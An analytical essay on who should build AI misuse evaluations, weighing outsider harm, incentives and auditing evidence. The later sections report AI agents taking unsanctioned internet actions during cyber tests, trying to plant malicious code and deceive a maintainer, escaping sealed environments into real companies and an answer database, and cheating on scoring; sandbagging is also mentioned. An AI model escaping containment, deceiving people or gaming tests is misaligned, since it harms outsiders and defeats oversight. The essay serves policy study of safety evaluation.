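# Who should develop AI misuse evaluations: weighing harm to outsiders, uncertainty of the risk and standardisation of methods

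## The decision to be made and the four ways to get an evaluation built

An AI misuse evaluation tests how far an AI model, or the safeguards around it, would let a person cause serious deliberate harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the control systems of a power grid. AI companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Governments use them to learn what a new model would enable criminals and hostile states to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure what it tends to do. A misuse evaluation can be either kind, because skill at cyber offence is a capability, while the paper lists resistance to a malicious user among its alignment checks.

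Government AI safety institutes (AISIs), AI companies and third-party evaluators (organisations that are neither the government nor the company whose model is under test) can all build misuse evaluations. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose among them. They argue that the choice could affect how many evaluations exist, how many risks they cover, how soon they are ready and how well they measure.

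### From threat model to score

*Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, guidance from the third-party evaluator Irregular, recommends starting with the decision that the results are meant to support. The next step is a threat model, which describes the kinds of threat that could arise once models with certain capabilities are available, broken down by attacker, target or type of operation. Evaluators then derive specific risk scenarios from the threat model before they design the test.

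The designers must then turn a scenario into something they can test. Thurnherr and colleagues give the example of whether a language model would help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen. An evaluation might draw on questions from subject experts, prompting strategies, classified data about existing engineered pathogens, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

Test items range from short questions to long tasks. In the simplest tests, evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. As an example of longer tasks, UK AISI, a British government institute, tested seven models in early 2026 on two custom-built cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model must carry out a long sequence of attack steps.

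A model's first answer rarely shows all it can do, so evaluators also need a method of elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. They may refine the prompts, train the model further on relevant material (fine-tuning), allow it more computation, or wrap it in software that supplies tools and splits the work into steps (scaffolding). UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on computation changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents could solve. Poor elicitation can therefore give a reassuringly low score to a model that is capable of more.

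The last step is scoring, which needs a rule for what counts as success and often a second model to apply it. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so whoever writes the scoring rule also has to decide how to treat a pass that a model got by cheating.

### Developing, running and judging

Developing an evaluation means designing the test and its scoring. Running it means applying it to a model, and judging it means deciding what the results imply. One organisation can do all three, or three organisations can do one each. UK AISI released dozens of evaluations as open-source software in November 2024, which let anyone with access to a model run tests that others had developed.

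Buck, writing on the forum LessWrong, would keep judging evidence well apart from the rest of the work. He distinguishes generating facts, as UK AISI and the third-party evaluator METR do when they test for dangerous capabilities, from analysing evidence, as METR did when it reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. He argues that the two require different skills and that the analyst usually works several steps away from whoever produced a given fact, so one organisation gains little by doing both. He finds it odd that well-known papers, including Shevlane and colleagues', conflate the two.

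Thurnherr and colleagues give reasons why the boundaries still blur. Interpreting a result correctly can require detailed knowledge of the technical approach behind the test, its developers' expertise and the access they had to a model. Those who will run a test may want to monitor its development or receive detailed reports on it. Some elicitation is also specific to one model. The evaluator tries a prompt, looks at the answer and tries again, so developing the test and running it are the same activity and need the same access.

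Good records can remove much of the difficulty of judging. Transparency matters especially when independent third parties develop an evaluation, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which breaks the process into elements that evaluators can report and compare. Records help less with model-specific elicitation, where the choice of who develops a test largely determines who runs it.

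### The actors and the four arrangements

The two AISIs that matter most here have both changed their names. The British one, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on AISI's *Fourth progress report*. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as shown on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Older sources call it the US AI Safety Institute or, later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The latest change accompanied a presidential order of September 2026 that made "super intelligence" the federal term for AI, described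 in Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISSI's tasks include voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluators, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security, with cyber, biological and chemical risks listed first.

Third-party evaluators include METR, Irregular and Apollo Research, along with academics and independent researchers. AI companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues named three sources of evaluations: the companies themselves, outside researchers to whom the companies give access, and external auditors, whose ecosystem they called under-developed. They did not list government bodies that build their own tests as a separate source.

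Thurnherr and colleagues identify four ways to get an evaluation built. An AISI can develop it from start to finish, perhaps consulting weapons experts elsewhere in government. It can also contract outside specialists and develop the evaluation with them. A funder can give grants to third parties, who work on their own. Finally, the AI company can develop the evaluation itself, under a voluntary commitment or a legal mandate. The mandate might name particular evaluations or set aside a share of the company's budget or computing power for evaluation science.

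| Arrangement | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI alone | Information security; independence; access to classified information | Takes a lot of resources; does nothing to build up a field of evaluators |
| AISI with contracted experts | Specialised expertise; easier oversight; access to classified information | Takes a lot of resources; costs of coordination |
| Grants to third parties | Builds up the field; replication; room for experimental approaches | Less quality control and oversight; less public accountability |
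| AI company | High expertise; cost-effective | Conflict of interest; less quality control and oversight |

An AISI is independent of AI companies, but that does not protect it from its own government. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the centre's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring it more prominence and money. CAISSI also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Thurnherr and colleagues had warned more generally that an AISI could become a "single point of failure" if its funding fell, which is one reason they want a diverse field of evaluators.

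The grants row covers two different situations, because the money can come from an AI company or from an AISI or foundation. An evaluator that depends on continued demand from the companies it assesses has a motive to please them, as the paper points out. A government grant removes that motive but leaves the problem of quality control, since the funder may know little about how the evaluator built the test.

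A company that develops its own evaluation may build a test its model is likely to pass. Developers can also prompt or train a model to hide particular capabilities, which is known as sandbagging. Still, Shevlane and colleagues argued that nothing can substitute for internal evaluation, because a company's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get.

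### Who is capable

Thurnherr and colleagues choose among the actors in two stages. They first ask who could develop a given evaluation, which depends on skills, security clearance, model access and money.

Developing an evaluation takes knowledge of both the risk and the method. Even a simple set of virology questions may need a virologist to write it. Knowledge of the method can include how to prompt a model, how its internals work, or what changes when a company deploys it. A public or private body that lacks either kind of knowledge can acquire it, given enough resources and time.

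The need for security clearance is the criterion most open to exaggeration. In November 2026 the US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). UK AISI made a milder claim in 2024, that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring national-security information into their tests. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas. But they add that much of the development of biological evaluations needs no clearance, since a test can measure skills that aren't secret, such as how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods. This is compatible with Gottheimer's position, because he was speaking of government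 reviews before a model's release, which involve running tests and judging the results, and a third party can develop a test that officials with clearance later run.

Model access comes in degrees. With black-box access an evaluator sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. Grey-box access shows some of the internals, and white-box access shows all of them. The level an evaluator needs for development depends on several things:

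- Elicitation. A test that works on any model needs no access to the particular model that someone will later run it on. A test that depends on repeated tuning against one model does.
- Release plans. If a company will publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, misusers will be able to fine-tune it, and evaluators need to be able to do the same. UK AISI's October 2026 study of open-weight protein models bears this out: removing dangerous material from the training data worked as a safeguard, but did not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning. Weights can also leak, so Thurnherr and colleagues advise treating some closed models as if they were open.
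- Timing. Companies guard unreleased models more closely than released ones. Here governments may have an advantage over third parties. A US executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to draw up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners see them.

The last requirement is money for data, experts' time and computing. Computing costs are hard to keep down because, as UK AISI and Irregular found, evaluators need to give recent models large budgets of tokens (units of text) to see their cyber capabilities. An institute's budget can be modest. The Associated Press, for example, put CAISSI's at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

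Governments can change much of this. They can fund the work through grants and require companies to open their models to named evaluators. They can also support research interfaces, or arrangements for outsiders to work on a company's own servers, which give access without handing over the model. An actor that fails the first stage today may fail only because nobody has yet arranged the funding or access it needs.

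### Who is suitable

The second stage is to choose the best of the capable actors. The choice depends on who would produce an effective evaluation fastest or most efficiently, and on who is independent enough, given how much it matters to prevent the risk. Where a capable actor's interests diverge from the public's, it also depends on whether a public body could detect that the evaluation did not work, and how long that would take. Verifiability can partly replace independence, so a company with an obvious stake in the result may still be an acceptable choice if outsiders can readily check its test.

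Urgency can override the other considerations. When a reasonable worst case includes harm in the near term and no adequate evaluation exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would have whichever actor or combination of actors is quickest build one. They set no threshold for "near term", so whoever invokes the exception has a good deal of discretion.

### Where externality, uncertainty and standardisation come in

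Thurnherr and colleagues announce nine criteria in their abstract but list eight in the section describing them. Four concern the risk: relevant expertise, the sensitivity of the information, urgency, and incentives to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: model access, cost, expertise again, and verifiability with documentation. In an appendix, they score suitability in three examples under different labels: risk externality (the part of the possible harm that falls on people outside the company and its customers), risk uncertainty and standardisation. These labels resemble factors that *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws from auditing in other industries, and Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge adapting that framework.

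Two of the labels have clear counterparts in the main text. Externality corresponds to the incentive to prevent harm, because a footnote there gives the likelihood and scale of the externality as a common proxy for how much prevention matters. Standardisation corresponds to verifiability, because a test is easier to check when it follows existing standards or other researchers have replicated it.

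No separate criterion covers risk uncertainty, meaning how little anyone knows about whether a harm would occur, how it would happen and how bad it would be. In their limitations, the authors acknowledge that several criteria depend on poorly studied questions, such as the scale of particular risks, and that the answers will change as capabilities spread and new risks appear. They also expect the right assignment to vary between countries, which differ in expertise, budgets and secrecy rules.

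The framework is best read as structured advice. It grew out of a workshop, its fifteen authors do not all endorse every point, and they say they do not intend to supply an algorithm detailed enough to make all such decisions. Some came from organisations with an interest in the answer. One worked at the UK institute, another at Apollo Research, and a third had worked on evaluations at OpenAI. Together they bring experience from each kind of actor, but the paper recommends public money for third-party evaluators and one of its authors worked for such an evaluator, so its criteria need to be tested on cases other than its own.

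## How much harm would fall on outsiders, and who has reason to prevent it

If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, much of the harm is an externality because it falls on patients, who neither made nor bought the model. Good evaluations cost money, and a company has less reason to spend money on preventing losses it does not bear. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that publicly accountable bodies should play a bigger part in developing an evaluation when both AI companies and third-party evaluators have interests that compete with preventing the harm.

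### Why a company buys too little testing

The economic argument goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which gives the example of a railway whose engines throw sparks into the surrounding woods. Unless the railway has to pay for the burnt trees, it has no financial reason to consider the damage, so it will spend too little on preventing fires. Stein and colleagues cite Pigou for the claim that externalities require government intervention, and apply it to AI companies, which could severely harm third parties who never agreed to the risk.

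Courts can correct much of this without a regulator, by making firms pay for the damage afterwards. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives two reasons why this might not be enough. A firm cannot pay for a harm larger than its assets, so any loss beyond that point does not affect its decisions. It may also escape a lawsuit, for instance because the victims cannot prove who caused the harm. But Shavell also noted that firms often know more than regulators about the risks they create, and that liability is usually cheaper to administer.

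A hypothetical example shows how far a company's financial interest in testing can fall short of society's. Suppose there is a 1% chance that misuse of a model causes $50bn of harm. A better test would cut the chance to 0.2%, because the company would act on the results. The expected harm would fall from $500m to $100m, a saving of $400m, so the test would be worthwhile for society if it cost $60m. But the company can lose at most $5bn before it goes bankrupt, so its expected loss would fall only from $50m to $10m. Buying the test would save it $40m and leave it $20m worse off overall.

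Let Δp be the reduction in the probability of harm, H the size of the harm, L the most the company can lose and c the cost of the test. Society gains from the test when Δp × H is greater than c. A company that looks only at its own losses will buy the test when Δp × L is greater than c. With the numbers above, a test that costs between $40m and $400m is worth buying for society but not for the company. The $60m test would be worth buying for the company only if it could lose more than $7.5bn.

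A large AI company may well have more than $5bn to lose. For such a company, the second of Shavell's problems is probably more serious. In a misuse case, a criminal does the damage, and the victims would have to show that the model made a difference. If a company has $50bn to lose but only a one in ten chance of losing in court, its expected loss if the harm occurs is $5bn. It therefore saves the same $40m and makes the same decision.

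The calculation also leaves out what a bad result would cost the company. Suppose the test has a one in twenty chance of revealing a danger that delays a release and loses the company $1bn in sales. That adds an expected cost of $50m, which leaves the company $70m worse off for buying the test. Even if the whole $50m were also a loss to society, society would still be $290m better off. The prospect of delay affects the design of the test as well as the decision to buy one, because the company does better with a test that is less likely to find a danger.

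This argument supports funding the test or requiring it, but leaves open who should develop it. A government could cover the company's shortfall, which is $70m including the prospect of delay, or legally require the company to do the work. Either would be enough if officials could tell a good $60m test from a poor one. If they can't, the company can meet its obligation with a test that finds little. A large externality is therefore a reason for an independent developer only when outsiders would also struggle to check the company's work.

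Governments seem to have reasoned along these lines in other industries. Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing regimes and found public bodies more involved where potential harm to third parties was high. The same was true where risks were uncertain, information was sensitive or claims were costly to verify. In aircraft certification, public bodies take a large part in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies only judge the auditors. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive. It did not measure whether the regimes worked, and it cannot isolate the effect of potential harm to third parties, because it covers only nine cases and several of the factors tend to occur together.

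### What the AI company stands to gain or lose

A company has reasons to want a good misuse evaluation as well as reasons to avoid one. A missed danger could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Some evidence suggests that companies will make substantial sacrifices to avoid this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed what the company had done since July, when its models broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused internal training, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

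These measures followed a public incident in which everyone knew whose models were responsible, and reputation works best in such cases. If a criminal quietly used a model to plan an attack, the public might never learn which model had helped, or that one had helped at all. So reputation has much the same weakness as liability, and it works least well for the harms that misuse evaluations are meant to prevent.

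A company can also benefit from a high score on a test of dangerous skills. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht points out that evidence of a dangerous skill is also evidence of a capable model. Companies can promote such findings through the access they give evaluators and what they feature in release documents. If he is right, a company benefits most from a test that makes its model look powerful and its safeguards look adequate. Anyone checking a company's evaluation for bias should therefore examine the safeguard tests as closely as the capability tests.

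### What third-party evaluators depend on

A third-party evaluator may rely on AI companies for income, and even one that takes no money from them needs access to their models. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. A foundation can replace a company's fees but can't provide this access, so an evaluator has some reason to worry about losing it after publishing an unwelcome result.

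Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could act as brokers for risks that would mainly harm others, including catastrophic misuse. An AISI could negotiate adequate model access on an evaluator's behalf, which would also let officials see what the contracts contain. They add that evaluators who don't know what liability they might face may feel pressured to accept exploitative contracts.

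Leicht is concerned about different ties. Many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with the policy organisations that campaign for governments to use evaluations. He argues that the campaigners are in effect advocating continued funding for their sister organisations. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Leicht writes that the conflict was eventually remedied but arguably hurt the bill's supporters politically in the meantime.

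Leicht also thinks that attention rewards dramatic results. A model that does something frightening in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that does it in 50%, so evaluators have little incentive to work on the difference. This would push them towards alarm, whereas dependence on clients pushes them towards reassurance. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out, because they affect different organisations and different parts of the work. Leicht offers no measurements of either effect, and he says he is not commenting on the technical quality of evaluations. His evidence supports a claim about credibility, namely that opponents of regulation can easily point to the funding links, whether or not those links have changed any results.

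Leicht proposes that organisations that run evaluations should not also argue that others should be required to commission them. Evaluators would become more like ordinary commercial firms, less attached to a mission, and AISIs and civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation industry would commission their work. The evaluators would still want to please their clients, so the proposal depends on the client not being the company whose model is being tested.

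### What governments want

The case for a public body is that it has no product to sell and answers, at least indirectly, to the people who would suffer the harm. But it has political interests, and it answers to the people of only one country, while the harm from an engineered pathogen would cross borders. In the calculation above, a country that expected to suffer a tenth of the $50bn harm would save $40m from the better test, the same as the company. If it considered only its own losses, it would not pay $60m either. Several countries together might, which is one argument for Thurnherr and colleagues' suggestion that some AISIs could develop and run critical evaluations on behalf of others.

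National interests affected who could test new models in the autumn of 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies not to share their September releases with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies". Earlier that month, UK AISI had also not received pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

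Access returned in October. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described the change as a win for the prime minister, who had presented Britain as an honest broker between nations. Britain therefore has both a diplomatic and a safety interest in its institute's access.

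UK AISI depends on AI companies somewhat like a private evaluator does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They still judge the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Public funding means an institute doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs their permission unless a law, or a government with enough bargaining power, secures access.

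### What happened when auditors stopped working for the firms they audited

A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence of how much these conflicts can distort a test. Certain industrial plants there had to commission an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the two-year experiment with the state regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Stein and colleagues cite it on the importance of auditors' independence.

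The researchers randomly selected 233 of the experiment's 473 plants for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform changed several things at once: the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been.

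Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread among readings. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

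The experiment is good evidence that private auditors will misreport on a large scale when they depend on the firms they audit, and that the same kind of auditor can report far more honestly under different rules. It therefore weakens the argument that conflicts of interest justify a government monopoly. Gujarat's regulator got better audits by changing who appointed, paid and checked the auditors, without taking over the work itself.

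It is harder to say how far the effect sizes carry over to AI. The Gujarat auditors measured known pollutants against a numerical limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement at the same chimney. Misuse evaluations have no agreed unit, and two competent teams may get different scores from the same model because one elicits more of its ability, so a second team would find it harder to tell a dishonest result from a difference in method. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants and a pool of interchangeable auditors than with a few AI companies and a few specialised evaluators.

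The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas UK AISI cannot even require a company to hand over a model. The experiment concerned the running and reporting of an existing test, but the developer of an AI evaluation decides what to measure. A biased developer doesn't need to falsify a reading if it can choose a test that the model will pass. The Gujarat experiment may therefore understate the problem for evaluation development, and repeated measurement would not fully solve it. An outside reviewer would have to examine the design too. Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment is also of limited use to a government that can afford only one of them.

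### How to grade externality

To use externality as a criterion, a decision-maker has to grade it. As a preliminary guide to what counts as serious, Thurnherr and colleagues quote part of the definition of a "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act. That part covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to their health, or "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The Act also lists serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

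Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model would help someone attack a regional power grid. The evaluator first chooses a specific scenario, such as a two-day blackout in winter, and identifies who would suffer. Hospital patients and households count as outsiders, but losses to the AI company and its customers are excluded. The evaluator then compares the outcome with the definition. A two-day blackout is a serious disruption but hardly an irreversible one, so on a literal reading the infrastructure clause would not apply. The first clause would apply if patients died because their equipment lost power. The word "indirectly" matters here because the model would contribute to those deaths only through the attacker's decision to act.

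This definition sets a minimum level of seriousness. It was meant for deciding which incidents are serious, not for ranking risks, and one death and a million deaths both meet it. Almost any scenario that someone would build a misuse evaluation for also meets it, because misuse evaluations are by definition about serious deliberate harm.

The worked examples in Thurnherr and colleagues' appendix have this problem. They cover detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, help with biological weapons from unclassified information, and cyber misuse, and all three score high on externality. Yet the authors recommend that AISIs and other public bodies develop only the first evaluation in-house. For the other two, they recommend funding third parties and perhaps requiring companies to develop tests that outsiders can verify. The difference must come from other features of the cases, such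 as the classified information and extensive model access that the first evaluation needs.

The criterion is better at separating misuse evaluations from other kinds. UK AISI's blog also lists tests of whether models flatter their users and whether they disclose that they are AI systems when asked. Few people would argue that public safety requires a government to develop those tests. Within misuse, fraud might deserve a lower grade. In 2026 the institute published a method for measuring how much text-based models can help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Individual frauds can ruin their victims, but the harm usually comes in many separate losses, and there is warning before it becomes catastrophic.

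A grader could make the criterion more informative by comparing the harm with what the company could lose. For example, suppose a fraud risk has a plausible total loss of $2bn and courts would reliably hold the company to account for all of it. A test that cut the probability by 0.8 percentage points would reduce the expected loss by $16m for both society and the company, so both would want the test if it cost $10m and neither would if it cost $60m. The harm is large and falls on outsiders, but the company's incentive matches the public's. In the $50bn case, the harm is ten times what the company can lose, and that ratio is a better guide to the need for independence than the word "high".

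Stein and colleagues instead use the severity and likelihood grades in a national risk register. Both methods need estimates of probability and scale that nobody can make with confidence for a new misuse risk. A grader should at least write the estimates down as orders of magnitude, so that someone who disagrees can see whether the dispute is about the size of the harm, its probability or the company's ability to pay.

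### When the test itself harms outsiders

The calculation so far includes only the harm that a good test would prevent. In the summer of 2026, three sets of incidents showed that running a cyber evaluation can also put outsiders at risk. They involved a government institute, a private contractor and an AI company.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models attempted a security challenge over 122 runs. To measure the models' full ability, the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving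 it, who refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, since later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind.

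The incident began on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute attributed the behaviour partly to its own choices. It had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. An error in some task prompts also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, though agents misbehaved in runs without that error too. The institute had accepted open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

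Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model got out of an environment supplied by the contractor Irregular and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Irregular had intended its tests to be sealed off from the internet, and the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* describes two of the incidents. In one, a model attacked a company that happened to share a domain name with the fictional target, and reached its production data and credentials over four test runs. In the other, 15 outside systems downloaded malicious code that everyone involved had believed was contained.

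OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had a similar incident in Irregular's environment. A model exploited a real website with the same name as an invented target, then found and used credentials for the site. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, attributes the matching name to a mistake by its staff, who had believed that the name belonged to no real entity.

During OpenAI's testing in July, versions of its models without the usual guardrails escaped from an isolated test environment through a software vulnerability. They then broke into a database containing the answers to the test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight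 onto people who were not even passengers.

| Who built the test environment | Intended boundary | What went wrong | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (government) | Open internet, but attacks only on a simulated network | No rules on internet use; no live monitoring; some faulty prompts | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code; no resulting harm found |
| Irregular (third party) | No internet access | Misconfigured environment; invented name matched a real one | Unauthorised access to real organisations' systems |
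| OpenAI (AI company) | Isolated test environment | Models got out through a software vulnerability | Break-in at Hugging Face |

These incidents are not a fair basis for ranking the three kinds of actor, because the number of runs differs enormously, as do the difficulty of the tasks, the safeguards in force and the definition of an incident. UK AISI, for example, counted individual actions, while Anthropic counted breaches of organisations. The cases do show that neither public accountability nor private expertise was enough to keep a test contained.

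Several of the causes lay in the test's design, including the fictional name, the faulty prompt and the decision that the agents needed the internet. The ability to keep a test from reaching outsiders should therefore be a factor in choosing who develops an evaluation, as well as who runs it. For tests of capable agents, it should be added to Thurnherr and colleagues' list of requirements.

The externality argument also applies to containment, most strongly for small evaluators. Suppose a dangerous test carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $20bn accident, an expected cost to society of $20m. A company with $5bn to lose would count only $5m of that, and a contractor worth $100m would count $100,000. Neither has enough financial reason to pay for the containment society would want, and the contractor has almost none beyond its reputation and contracts. To encourage new entrants,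 Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISIs might take on third-party evaluators' liability in the short term. This looks riskier in this light, because it would remove what little financial incentive the contractor had, unless the AISI also set and inspected its security arrangements.

### The security changes that followed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most evaluation activity. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority on cyber security, had supported the work.

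One of the changes was tighter control of internet access. In August the institute had said it would build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had in its other evaluations, and that staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It had also promised real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the permitted scope. The remaining change was that test designers should now assume a capable model may try to exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do if it did, and check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

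The institute described this as the first phase of continuing work. The changes address the causes it had identified, but the October announcement is the institute's own account of its security. In August it had said it intended to have METR independently review the incident and was still deciding the scope of the review.

OpenAI went further in restricting its models during training. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after an agent in a supposedly sealed environment reached an outside chatbot. When it resumed training, it blocked internet access (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). It had earlier used AI agents to search for weaknesses in the few connections it had kept for purposes such as logging, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one. By November OpenAI was also monitoring all internal uses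 of its models that involved tools, because it had concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone.

Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards and began work on a paper about containment practices. OpenAI said it would review its own rules for outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and when a test must stop. Some such rules are clearly necessary, but they also give OpenAI more control over how outsiders test its models, and it could refuse a demanding test on security grounds when its real objection was commercial. An AISI or another body without a stake in the result would be better placed to settle such disputes.

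Containment also makes tests less realistic. UK AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a model that can't download ordinary tools may look less capable than it is. Simulation can partly solve this problem. In September the institute reported that, in an entirely simulated test, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The test measured the kind of behaviour that had endangered real people in July, but without putting anyone at risk. Its value depends on the models behaving in a simulated network as they would in a real one.

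## How uncertain the risk is

Evaluators may not know whether a model behaves in a simulated network as it would in a real one. They may also be wrong about how an attacker would use the model, or about how likely and how large the harm is. Stein and colleagues group all of this under "risk uncertainty", which they measured in established industries by the length of ISO standards and the share of standards still under development. An official choosing who should develop a misuse evaluation does better to grade the three uncertainties separately, because different research reduces each of them.

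### What an official has to grade

A threat model assumes a route to harm. In biology, that route is often a novice following a chatbot's advice in a laboratory, but the danger could instead come from trained scientists who use AI to design something new. We learn little about one route from an accurate test of the other. An official could grade this uncertainty by asking several experts to list, separately, the steps an attacker would have to take and to mark the hardest. The uncertainty is low if the lists agree with one another and with past attacks, and high if the experts disagree about where most attackers would fail. In biology, it looks high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe significant disagreement among experts over tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and cannot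 easily get from a text.

Even if the route is right, success on a test may not carry over to the real world, so the official should look for a comparison between test results and real outcomes. The uncertainty is low if the comparison used current models and the two agree, medium if it used older models or a narrower setting, and high if nobody has made one or the results conflict.

The likelihood and size of the harm are harder to check, because there have been few biological attacks and estimates rest largely on judgement. An official can collect forecasts and compare those at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Uncertainty is low if the higher forecast is less than ten times the lower, and high if it is more than a hundred times the lower. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance stops the official from choosing a grade and then finding reasons for it.

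### A trial of novices in a laboratory

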